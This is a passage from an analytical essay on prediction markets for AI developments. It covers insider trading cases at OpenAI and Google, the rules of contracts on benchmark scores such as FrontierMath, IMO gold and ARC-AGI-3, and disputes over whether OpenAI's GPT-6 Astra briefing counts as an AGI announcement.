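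This worked well for Fable 5. In early June 2026, people noticed listings for "claude-fable-5" on sites that track new models, and Manifold's *Claude Fable released by June 17?* (2026) cites these listings as background. The play-money contract resolved Yes on 9 June. Its creator had a full name to work with, and the rules accepted any variation of "Claude Fable". They also counted access for developers or through a major cloud catalogue as a release, so the outcome depended less on how Anthropic presented the launch.

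The February leak misled traders because they inferred too much from it. A version string is good evidence that a model exists and is being tested, but weaker evidence of a release date, since companies test some models they never release and may release others under a different name. A price of 86% implied an 86% chance that the company would release the model under the leaked name within eight weeks.

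Outsiders who trade on such traces generally do it without breaking a promise to anyone. Employees can skip the detective work.

### The OpenAI dismissal and the suspicious wallets

In February 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had fired an employee over trades on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the report at length. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, had told staff that the person "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets (e.g. Polymarket)". OpenAI did not identify the employee or the trades. WIRED called it the first confirmed case of a large technology company firing someone over such trades.

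The report also carried an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company. Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, where anyone can see what each wallet (an account without a name attached) bought and when. Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets since March 2023 as suspected insider trades, based on factors including each wallet's age, its trading history and the size of its bets on events at OpenAI. The trades concerned the release dates of GPT-5, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's web browser, and whether Sam Altman would remain chief executive. In the 40 hours before the browser launch, 13 wallets with no earlier trades bet a combined $309,486 on the right outcome.

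That is suspicious, and Matt Saincome, the chief executive of Unusual Whales, thinks the secret was getting out. But a blockchain doesn't record who owns a wallet or what the owner knew. The thirteen wallets could belong to thirteen employees, to one employee, or to an outsider who had found a trace in the code and wanted to hide the size of his bet. One flagged wallet made over $16,000 from a bet on Altman's return, placed two days after the board removed him in November 2023, and never traded again. Its owner may have heard something from a board member, or may have guessed correctly from the news.

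The result also depends on how many innocent traders the screen examines. Suppose 5,000 new wallets bet on AI releases and 50 of them belong to insiders. A screen that catches 80% of the insiders and wrongly flags only 1% of the others would flag 40 insiders and about 50 innocent traders, so more than half of those flagged would be innocent. Looking for suspicious wallets after the outcome is known makes false accusations more likely. If 200 strangers each open a wallet and bet on a different longshot with a 10% chance, about 20 of them will win, and each winner will look like an insider. A fair comparison would include new wallets that made large bets just before an expected launch and lost.

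The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) ran a much larger screen, examining 78,496 bets on unlikely outcomes on Polymarket and sorting the 12,355 wallets behind them by behaviour. It put 556 wallets, or 4.5%, in a group of potential insiders, and identified 152 suspicious wallets in markets on military events. Investigators can use these counts to decide where to start, but as with the smaller screen, proof requires records that usually only a company or a court can obtain, such as who opened which file and who controls the account. OpenAI could use such records in its own investigation, but it didn't disclose the trades, so nobody outside the company can say whether the dismissed employee owned any of the 60 wallets.

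### The Google case

On 27 May 2026, prosecutors unsealed a complaint accusing Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer who lives in Switzerland, of trading on inside information on Polymarket as "AlphaRaccoon". According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, he used an internal tool marked "Google Confidential", then risked about $2.75 million between 15 October and 4 December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. He is charged with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The charges remain allegations, and his lawyers moved to dismiss them in September, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

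DeFi Rate's *CFTC Sues Google Employee Over Alleged Insider Trading on Polymarket* reports that the civil complaint alleges trades "with near-perfect accuracy" in at least 23 contracts on Google's Year in Search, the annual list of the most popular searches. The trades weren't about AI, although Bug's *Trgovanje povlaštenim informacijama*, an article in a Croatian technology magazine, describes the information as being about product launches. Still, a model's launch date is the same kind of secret as a list of searches. Many employees can look up either one, the company will publish it within weeks, and until recently nobody outside could bet on it.

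### Who may trade

Employers were slow to react. Semafor asked more than 100 firms in March, and its *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reports that few had explicit rules. OpenAI had recently updated its policy to ban bets that use confidential information. Google had no comment. Some firms have since gone further. Bug reports that the investment manager Federated Hermes forbids staff even to hold an account on a prediction market.

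The two main venues, Polymarket and Kalshi, started from opposite positions on insider trading. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, praised the "financial incentive to divulge information to the market" in a 2025 interview, and told another interviewer that traders with an edge were a good thing. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports those remarks along with Kalshi's announcement, in the week of the OpenAI story, that it had banned two people for insider trading, including a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast.

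Kalshi's ban on insider trading is broader than federal law. The CFTC relies on its anti-fraud rule, Rule 180.1. Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026) explains that a trader with secret information generally breaks this rule only if they obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty to whoever it came from. An Anthropic engineer who bets on a launch date she learned at work would fit that description. A stranger who overhears her in a café probably wouldn't, because he owes Anthropic nothing. Kalshi's rules bar both, since they cover anyone with access to material non-public information. They also bar anyone who can influence the outcome, such as the executive who sets the date.

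Traders with inside knowledge are hard to catch. According to Bug, Kalshi asks users who trade on sensitive company markets to state their employer. On Polymarket's international venue, an employer checking on its staff can see only wallets, not who owns them.

National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* describes the four cases the CFTC had brought by October 2026, including Spagnuolo's. Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a soldier, allegedly made over $400,000 by trading on classified plans to capture Venezuela's president. Gabriel Perez, a White House teleprompter operator, bet on words in the president's speeches and gave up $107,539 in profits. George Santos, a former congressman, bet on whether he would attend an event, and the CFTC charged him with manipulation because he had made misleading statements about it. None of the cases concerns the release of an AI model, but Santos's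 comes closest to the situation of an AI executive who hints at a launch while holding contracts on it.

The law behind these cases is unsettled. The CFTC treats event contracts as swaps, a class of derivative, and a contract qualifies only if the event could have financial, economic or commercial consequences. Van Dyke argued that his contracts didn't qualify. In late October a judge let the charges stand but left that question for later, according to Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026). Two weeks later another New York judge held that sports contracts on the exchange Novig are not swaps, as The Block's *New York federal judge denies Novig's injunction bid* (2026) reported. Contracts on AI releases should be more likely to qualify than contracts on sport or a list of popular searches, since a major launch can affect the sales of the developer and its rivals, but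 no court has ruled on one in these cases. Spagnuolo's lawyers argue separately that he traded outside the United States. If that argument succeeds, many trades on Polymarket's international venue could fall outside the CFTC's jurisdiction.

On 23 November the CFTC finalized permanent data-reporting requirements for certain event contracts, according to CNA's *CFTC finalises permanent data-reporting rules for event contracts*. The requirements come with a guidebook on information that identifies traders. National Law Review's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026) notes that some of them won't apply before 26 July 2027. Jarvis (2026), in *CFTC's Prediction Market Plan Under White House Review*, reports that the agency has also sent the White House a final rule on its wider oversight of prediction markets.

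### Whether insiders improve the forecast

The blogger Scott Alexander has argued that insiders make prediction markets more accurate. If a market is meant to tell the public what will happen, excluding the people who know seems perverse. An employee who buys at 40 cents because she has seen the launch schedule makes the price more accurate, and readers can see that price for free.

The usual reply is that somebody has to be on the other side of her trade. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening. One trader in ten knows the outcome, and the other nine buy Yes or No at random. If the event is going to happen, 55% of orders will be for Yes (the informed 10% plus half of the remaining 90%). If it isn't, only 45% will be. A dealer who wants to break even must therefore sell Yes at 55 cents and buy it at 45. More generally, if a share *a* of the traders are insiders, the prices are (1 +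 *a*)/2 and (1 − *a*)/2, so the spread equals *a*. An ordinary trader who buys Yes pays five cents more than it is worth, and that money covers what the dealer loses to insiders.

Alexander's point holds in the same example. Each extra order for Yes multiplies the odds of the event by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, so ten more orders for Yes than for No raise the price from 50% to 88%. But if half of the ordinary traders leave because they keep losing, insiders make up 18% of those who remain, and the spread widens to 18 cents. The wider spread drives out more people. In the worst case, only insiders are willing to trade, and they can't make any money because nobody will take the other side.

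How much this matters depends on how far away the event is. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 is a useful test. A week earlier, the contract for a launch by 31 May stood at 38% (Miller, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 Release*), or about 0.75% a day if spread evenly over the 51 days left. On 15 April, the contract for a launch on exactly 16 April stood at 46% (Miller, 2026, *Anthropic Confirms Claude Opus 4.7 Release, Boosts Prediction Market Confidence*). Within days, then, traders were giving that date about 60 times the chance implied by an even spread. The contract went to 100% when Anthropic announced the release.

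It is unclear whether insiders took part. Value The Markets' *Impact of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 Release on Market Predictions* points to documentation updates and earlier communications from Anthropic, which outsiders could have read. The market was also thin. More than $130,000 had changed hands, but a $258 order was enough to move the price five points, and a single large order probably caused one jump from 55% to 70%. An employee or someone guessing could have moved the price a long way with a few thousand dollars.

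Either way, the market's forecast became sharp only at the very end. A week out, prices implied that a launch by the end of May was less likely than not. The forecast could hardly have been much better months earlier, because insiders know a launch date only once the company has set one, and the company can still move it until shortly before the day, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The suspicious bets on OpenAI's browser also came late, with all 13 wallets arriving in the last 40 hours.

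However, Google, Ford and other companies have run prediction markets among their staff, and Banyan Hill's *The Future Is an Asset*, an investment newsletter, reports that researchers found these markets cut forecasting error by as much as 25% compared with expert forecasts. Engineers often know that a product is slipping well before the official schedule changes, and prices on public markets could in principle reflect that knowledge weeks ahead. But a company that runs an internal market invites its staff to trade and loses nothing when they reveal what they know. On a public market, the same staff would risk their jobs and possibly prosecution, which makes a quick bet on a near-certain launch more tempting than a longer-term bet on a hunch that the schedule will slip.

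A few days' warning of a launch is worth little to somebody who uses release contracts to follow AI development, since the announcement will come soon anyway. A forecast would help more in the months before, when the people who could supply one are mostly outsiders willing to study a company's habits and tie up their money. These outsiders are also the traders most likely to give up if they keep losing to employees in the final week. Kalshi's ban is therefore worth having if Kalshi can enforce it, even though it makes some prices less accurate just before a launch.

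## Benchmark scores

A contract on a benchmark score avoids the problems with names and launch dates. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed method of marking, so a model's score doesn't depend on what its maker calls it. The result is a dated number, often published by an outside organisation. Unlike ranks on Arena, scores can all rise when every company improves at once. These contracts seem to be the best available for learning what AI systems can do.

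### Prices on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). A model being tested can run Python code while it works and submits a short program that returns its answer. Only a correct answer earns a point, so nobody has to judge a proof. OpenAI funded the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems, so its staff may know roughly how a new model will score before traders do.

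Polymarket's *OpenAI GPT score on FrontierMath Benchmark by June 30?* (2026) offered contracts on whether any GPT model would reach a given score on Tiers 1–3, the main part of the benchmark. The rules count only results on Epoch's leaderboard, but allow "a consensus of credible reporting" as a second source. In mid-May, the 60% contract cost 66 cents and the 70% contract cost 25 cents. GPT-5.5 Pro had already scored 52.4%, so the 45% and 50% contracts cost 100 cents.

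Prices at several thresholds give more information than a single price. Here traders put a 34% chance on a best score below 60%, 41% on a score between 60% and 70%, and 25% on anything higher. If the 41% is spread evenly between 60% and 70%, the median forecast is 60 + 10 × (16/41), or about 64%, which would be a gain of 11 or 12 points in six weeks.

Total trading volume on that forecast was only $34,665. Orrery's *Will any OpenAI GPT model score at least 60% on the FrontierMath*, a listing for a contract on the same score, shows only about $2,200 in visible orders. The contract's price had fallen 38 points in a week to 24 cents, but the listing shows it as past its end date, so the fall may have reflected settlement more than news about the models.

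The expected gain may not have been a forecast of better models, either. On 11 May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Suppose a third of the recorded answers were wrong and no model matched them by accident. A perfect mathematician would then have scored only 67%, too low for the 70% contract. GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 52.4%, would have solved about 79% of the sound problems, so correcting the others could have lifted the same model past both thresholds. In the commentary on Polymarket's page, the review was expected to lower scores instead. Epoch published the corrected set on 12 June, 18 days before the deadline, and the contract's rules didn't specify which version of the benchmark to use.

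Another contract, Polymarket's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?* (2025), doesn't even specify a tier and refers only to "the FrontierMath Exam". Its price was 23% in mid-May 2026. In September, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part. Yes holders have a strong case if Tier 4 alone is enough, but No holders can argue that the exam means the whole benchmark. If the contract resolves Yes, the May price has a squared error of 0.593, much worse than the 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%.

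Other thresholds were too high for their deadlines. Manifold's *Will an AI score over 80% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025* resolved No on 1 January 2026. In June 2026 Orrery showed a contract on whether any model would reach an overall Arena score of 1520 by 30 September at 39 cents, with no trades in the previous 24 hours. The answer was probably No, because Anthropic won the September best-model contract and its best model was still below 1520 in November. Arena scores are relative, so 1520 isn't a fixed standard.

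### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school pupils, looks like a firmer standard. Contestants get two sessions of 4.5 hours to solve six problems worth 42 points in total, and about 10% of them won gold in 2025, according to Jackson (2025), in *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*

In November 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were debating how AI would develop and looked for a concrete event on which their forecasts differed. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their forecasts of whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in any year from 2022 to 2025, if it was built before that year's contest. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance to an AI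 solving the hardest problem.

He also worked out how much credibility each of them should gain. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit of evidence in his favour, because he had given that outcome twice the probability that Christiano did. If none did, Christiano would gain only log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit, because Yudkowsky had also expected that result.

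A Manifold user turned the disagreement into a play-money question, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Early on, another user bet the price down from 58% to 40% but expected the money to be tied up for years. The price rose by at least 20 percentage points when Google DeepMind announced a silver-level result in 2024. Before the 2025 contest, copies of the market page showed the price at 82% on one date and 45% on another.

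That movement reflected the question's wording as well as mathematics. Christiano had forecast an AI "built before the IMO", while Yudkowsky had written of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. The question would resolve Yes if either man acknowledged success. One Manifold trader kept wanting to bet but deciding against it, reasoning that by December every model would have seen the solutions online and the outcome would depend on whether two people thought the test was fair. Asked about this, Yudkowsky replied that he and Christiano would probably work out between them how their debate had been settled. Manifold also cancelled a version with cash prizes because, according to a comment on the site, the criteria weren't good enough.

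Before the contest, Christiano set out a stricter test for conceding. A company had to announce credibly that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had solved enough problems to win gold without partial credit. The AI had 4.5 hours for each day's problems, and the company couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best one. The company could grade its own answers if the grading looked defensible, and the AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check.

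In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Willison reported that OpenAI's model solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points, and that the company called it an experimental model that it did not plan to release for several months. Google's model solved the same five problems. According to Willison, the previous year's silver-medal systems needed people to translate the problems into formal language and took up to three days on some of them.

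Five complete solutions were just enough for gold without partial credit, so the results, as the companies reported them, seem to meet Christiano's test. One commenter on his post thought the OpenAI result didn't yet meet the bet's standards but was close to a win for Yudkowsky. Another thought it satisfied Yudkowsky's wording about technical capability. The Manifold price rose to 93%.

The real-money contracts relied on other judges. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* named the IMO Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm behind the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) prize. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* reproduces Polymarket's rules, which required the Grand Challenge or the AIMO to show that an AI had won. The Grand Challenge required a model to be open-source before the contest began, a condition Yudkowsky called a "foolish little real-world obstacle"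 in 2021. The OpenAI and Google models were closed. Two smaller Manifold questions, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) and *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, also resolved in opposite ways.

| Question | What it required | Price or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, gold by the end of 2025 | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges success | 93% after OpenAI's announcement |
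| Manifold, several olympiads | An AI wins gold before the end of 2025 | Yes for mathematics |
| Manifold, publicly accessible AI | Some members of the public could use the model before the contest | No |
| Polymarket, gold in 2025 | The Grand Challenge or the AIMO shows a win | 0.1 cents in the last trades |

Polymarket's contract had drawn 929 traders and $1 million, far more than the $88,019 on Kalshi's. Anyone who read its price as a forecast of mathematical ability would have concluded that AI had failed. In September 2025, two months after the announcements, Polymarket still treated IMO gold as undecided. Struct's *Nothing ever happens AI edition* describes a contract that would resolve to Yes if none of five events happened by the end of the year. The events included IMO gold, a GPT-5 score above 40% on Humanity's Last Exam (a test of expert-level questions in many subjects) and 85%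 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. Yes last traded at 99.9 cents.

The confusion returned in 2026, when Polymarket reused the rules. Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* shows Yes trading at 82 cents in June, with 99 traders. By August, Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* displayed both 15% and 22%. According to that page's commentary, which looks machine-written, several models had achieved perfect scores in July. If so, the price fell sharply after the models did better than ever, presumably because traders had read the rules more closely.

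If the July 2025 results count as gold, the squared error is 0.846 for Christiano's 8%, 0.706 for Yudkowsky's 16%, and 0.36 for Manifold's early price of 40%. The play-money traders therefore did better than both, though this is a single event. Christiano said he had first thought gold was out of reach by 2025 and revised his estimate within a week by looking at old problems. He acknowledged that public progress in mathematics over the next four years was near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

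Gold is also an inconsistent measure of ability. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* pointed out before the contest that the score required for gold depends on how well the human contestants do. An AI can therefore win in a year when the problems suit it. Christiano estimated that an AI that could handle geometry, certain standard types of algebra and the easiest problems would win gold in 10–20% of years. After the contest, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than anything AI had solved. On that view, even a contract with perfect rules would have resolved Yes without showing much progress.

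### When the test changes

Even when everyone accepts the judge, the test may change before the deadline. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. A model takes the test through a harness, software that presents each puzzle, stores the model's notes and carries out its moves. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% on one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. A contract on "90% on ARC-AGI-3" that didn't specify the harness could have paid either side.

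The foundation treats the Standard figure as the fair comparison between companies. A contract written months earlier couldn't have named the second harness, but it could have anticipated that there might be one:

> The market resolves Yes if the ARC Prize Foundation reports a verified score of at least 90% by 31 December 2026. If the foundation publishes more than one score for a model, only the score from the harness it uses to compare companies counts.

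Under this wording, the contract would not have resolved Yes on Astra's September result. The wording makes the outcome clear, but it leaves out that Astra could solve nearly everything with a better harness (the software and tools around the model), which matters to anyone who will use the model with one. A second contract that accepted any harness would cover this. The difference between the two prices would show how much traders expected the harness to add.

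Manifold users have already had disputes over test conditions. On a question about a 30% score on FrontierMath, one user wanted a Yes resolution because OpenAI had reported 32% for its o3-mini model with a Python tool. Another was confused about how OpenAI's figures related to the original FrontierMath paper. The creator of a later question couldn't decide whether to use Epoch's own tests, in which models had weaker support software, or the highest score anyone reported. He planned to ask somebody uninvolved to guess which model was really the best.

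FrontierMath's Tier 4 began with 50 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the June 2026 update corrected 12 and removed 7, leaving 43. A score of 90% required 45 right answers on the old set and requires 39 on the new one. If all 19 faulty problems had wrong recorded answers, even a perfect solver would have scored only 31 out of 50, or 62%, before the update. A contract that permanently required 90% on the original set could therefore have been impossible to win.

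It is therefore better to follow the corrections, up to a fixed moment:

> The market resolves Yes if any model's Tier 4 score on Epoch AI's website is at least 90% at noon Eastern time on 31 December 2026. It uses the newest version of the problem set that has published results. Later corrections do not change the outcome.

According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI adjusted published scores early in 2026 after fixing faulty problems. In a separate public example, the question contained an error, and several models had correctly answered it as written. Epoch keeps two of the 43 problems public and tests models on the other 41, so each problem is worth about 2.4 percentage points, and one correction can change the outcome of a close contract.

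In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults, and published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reported that at least 59.4% of these problems, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a programmer who wrote only correct fixes might have scored about 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the original fix can reproduce details that a faulty test requires, so a very high score might reflect memory more than skill.

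No wording can turn such a score into a good measure, but a contract can avoid paying on it:

> The market resolves to Yes if any model scores at least 90% on Epoch AI's own test by 31 December 2026. If Epoch AI stops running the test or declares it flawed before then, all trades are cancelled and the money is returned.

Epoch rated the benchmark "Flawed" on 3 September 2026 in its *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), so this contract would have ended in refunds unless a model had already reached 90%. The cancellation clause makes the contract conditional, so its price estimates the chance of a 90% score given that the benchmark remains credible. Researchers are more likely to examine or abandon a test as the top scores approach its limit, so such a contract may be cancelled just when it would become most informative.

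Better models also help to find faulty tests, as in Epoch's AI-assisted review. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by people, estimates that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. A five-year threshold contract would probably still be running after its benchmark had reached that ceiling.

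### A panel of experts on the same kind of number

Surveys also collect forecasts of benchmark scores. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and people with strong forecasting records about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming-contest problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14% for 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one of the benchmark's problem sets. Other sets may be harder, but the institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

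The panel also forecast the 80% time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. This is the length of task, based on the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes four times out of five. The median forecast for the best model at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) already reported 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) put the doubling time of this horizon at 4.2 months. At that rate, the best model would reach 3.4 hours in 4.2 × log₂(204/186) months, or about 17 days.

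This forecast also depends on the measurement staying the same. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR reported a correction that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut would reduce 3.4 hours to 2.7, so a contract on METR's figure would need the same protection against revisions as one on FrontierMath.

Neither of the panel's questions has a known market price, so the panel's accuracy can't be compared directly with traders'. A fair comparison would need contracts on the same benchmark and date, with enough thresholds to estimate the median, as was done for FrontierMath. It would also need prices from the day the panel answered, since traders who could see GPT-5.2's score would have an unfair advantage. The closest market evidence is mixed. The 23% price on a 90% FrontierMath score looks too low, as do the panel's forecasts, but the 39% price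 on an Arena score of 1520 was probably too high. Sarma and colleagues find that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check calibration, and a handful of thinly traded benchmark contracts adds little evidence.

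## Company announcements of AGI

Kalshi and Polymarket contracts on AGI announcements pay out based on what a company announces, without requiring any test of its system, so they avoid the problem of changing tests. Traders could still reasonably disagree about whether a statement counts as an announcement, such as the OpenAI president's remark to reporters on 3 September 2026 that he personally thought the company had reached AGI.

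### Three rules for similar events

Kalshi has two contracts, one on OpenAI achieving AGI and one on any company achieving it. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* reproduces the rules of the first, and its *When will any company achieve AGI?* covers the second. Polymarket's contract is on OpenAI only.

| Contract | What has to happen | Deadline | Resolution source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, OpenAI | OpenAI or "an official representative" announces that it has created AGI | 31 December 2026 | Official information from OpenAI, but also a consensus of credible reporting |
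| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | Before 2027, 2028 or 2030 | OpenAI |
| Kalshi, any company | A company officially and explicitly announces that it has achieved AGI | Several, the last before 2031 | The company, US securities filings and 19 news organisations |

Kalshi's any-company rules are the strictest about wording. The company must state that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI, and phrases such as "AGI-like", "AGI-level", "near-AGI" and "toward AGI" don't count. But any listed company can make the statement, and so can any private company whose finances or profile at least two of the named news organisations have covered. A small software firm that wants to lift its share price could settle the contract with a press release. If 200 companies each had an independent 0.2% chance of making such a claim in a given year, the chance of at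 least one claim would be 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 33%.

On 28 March 2026, traders put the chance that at least one company would announce AGI before 2030 at 57%, according to PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026). Six days later, Kalshi's price for an announcement by OpenAI before 2030 was 44%. The 13-point difference is roughly the chance that some other company announces AGI by then and OpenAI doesn't. That seems low for a group that includes Google, Anthropic, xAI, every Chinese developer and any small firm looking for attention, although the stricter wording of the any-company contract would narrow the gap a little.

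### The Astra briefing

At a press briefing for the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI president Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might later see Astra as the model that marked its arrival. He said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to Fortune (2026), he also said that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI, and that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the single big moment he once predicted.

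TechTrenches, a technology newsletter, quotes Brockman as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether the model met the definition. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to another journalist's report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). His parting words to the reporters were "Welcome to the AGI era."

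Reports of the briefing differed in ways that matter to traders. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that Brockman told journalists Astra qualifies as AGI. Axios described the same remarks as a personal belief and wrote that people could eventually see the model as the arrival of AGI. The opening of OpenAI's written announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned" and lists its benchmark scores, but does not call it AGI.

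### Did he announce it?

A Yes holder has a respectable case under Polymarket's rules. The president of OpenAI is surely an official representative, and he was speaking at the company's own press event. The rules don't require a written statement, a formal declaration or a definition of AGI. When the president of an AI company says "We're there" about AGI, the most natural reading is that his company has built it. At least one news outlet understood him that way.

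A No holder can answer that Brockman said "for me personally", which is how people signal that they are not speaking for their employer. A person could also believe that "the AGI era" has begun without claiming that OpenAI created an AGI. No is the better reading, mainly because Brockman avoided a reporter's question about whether he was making the announcement, which someone making it wouldn't normally do.

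The case is harder to settle because Polymarket's AGI rules name two kinds of source, "official information" and a "consensus of credible reporting", which can conflict. a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*, an essay from a venture-capital investor, describes a dispute over which of the two should decide a market on Venezuela's presidential election, on which people had traded more than $6 million. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. With AGI, the press could instead report an announcement that the company never confirms. Even clear press descriptions may not be enough. More than $200 million was at stake in a contract on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit. It first resolved Yes after the BBC and others described his outfit as a suit, but holders of the UMA token then voted to reverse that result.

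The essay argues more broadly that prices come to include traders' guesses about how the people resolving the market will rule. Suppose the chance of an unmistakable OpenAI announcement by the deadline is 5%, and that without one there is an 8% chance that voters accept Brockman's words. A Yes contract is then worth 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.08, or about 12.6 cents. More than half of that price would depend on how voters are expected to judge a briefing that has already taken place.

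A Yes resolution is harder to justify under Kalshi's contract on OpenAI. OpenAI is the only accepted source, so a headline in The Next Web doesn't count. A recording of the briefing might count as information from OpenAI, but the rules don't mention representatives, and to resolve the contract Yes, Kalshi's staff would have to treat the personal opinion of OpenAI's president as a company statement.

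The case for No is even clearer under the any-company rules, which require an official announcement and an explicit statement that the company has achieved AGI. Someone holding Yes could cite Axios, one of the 19 listed news organisations, which wrote that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has "reached" AGI, a verb the rules list. But that sentence was the reporter's summary of a personal view, and Brockman's own words were vaguer.

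Three days after the briefing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was even more explicit, writing on X that "AGI has arrived" (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). Huang speaks for Nvidia, a listed company, but he credited OpenAI's model. The contract pays when a company announces its own AGI, so his post shouldn't count either.

Kalshi could also settle at the last traded price, as it did over Cardi B's Super Bowl appearance. Fortune (2026) reported that a Yes holder then filed a CFTC complaint seeking $3,700. If Kalshi settled the OpenAI contract that way at 15 cents, nobody could give the forecast a Brier score. Kalshi has less reason to do so here because, unlike the Super Bowl, which was over that night, OpenAI's chance to make a plain announcement remains open before any of the deadlines. Kalshi can treat the September remarks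 as insufficient and leave the contract open.

### Since the briefing

Polymarket's contract appears to have stayed open through the first few days. On 7 September, Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Says AGI Has Arrived* (2026) promised readers crypto bettors' odds on an OpenAI announcement before 2027, which implies that the market was still trading. Unchallenged proposals take effect within hours, so either nobody had proposed Yes by then or another trader had objected to the proposal.

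As of 4 December 2026, it is unclear how far the price moved after the briefing, or whether anyone has since formally proposed or disputed a Yes. Unless a ruling has already closed them, Polymarket's contract and Kalshi's "before 2027" contract on OpenAI both run until 31 December 2026. The Polymarket price of 12% in early June would have a squared error of 0.014 if the answer is No and 0.774 if it is Yes. The larger error would be a harsh score for traders who correctly expected OpenAI to avoid a formal declaration and misjudged only how voters would treat an informal one.

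Polymarket's 2025 contract had the same wording but no such complication. It drew $358,000 from 1,000 traders, and Yes last traded at 0.1 cents, according to Struct.

### Two accounts behind a 12% price

By 11 June, 504 traders had traded about $78,000 in the 2026 contract, or about $155 each on average. The Information reported in late 2025 that bets on a single OpenAI model release had reached nearly $10 million.

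The price was based on little trading. Struct's copy of the trade record lists the 25 most recent entries, which go back about six days. Each trade appears once for each party, and some orders were filled in pieces, so the entries represent 11 orders for a total of about 329 contracts. The largest order was for 118 contracts, and the smallest was a sale of Yes contracts worth 16 cents.

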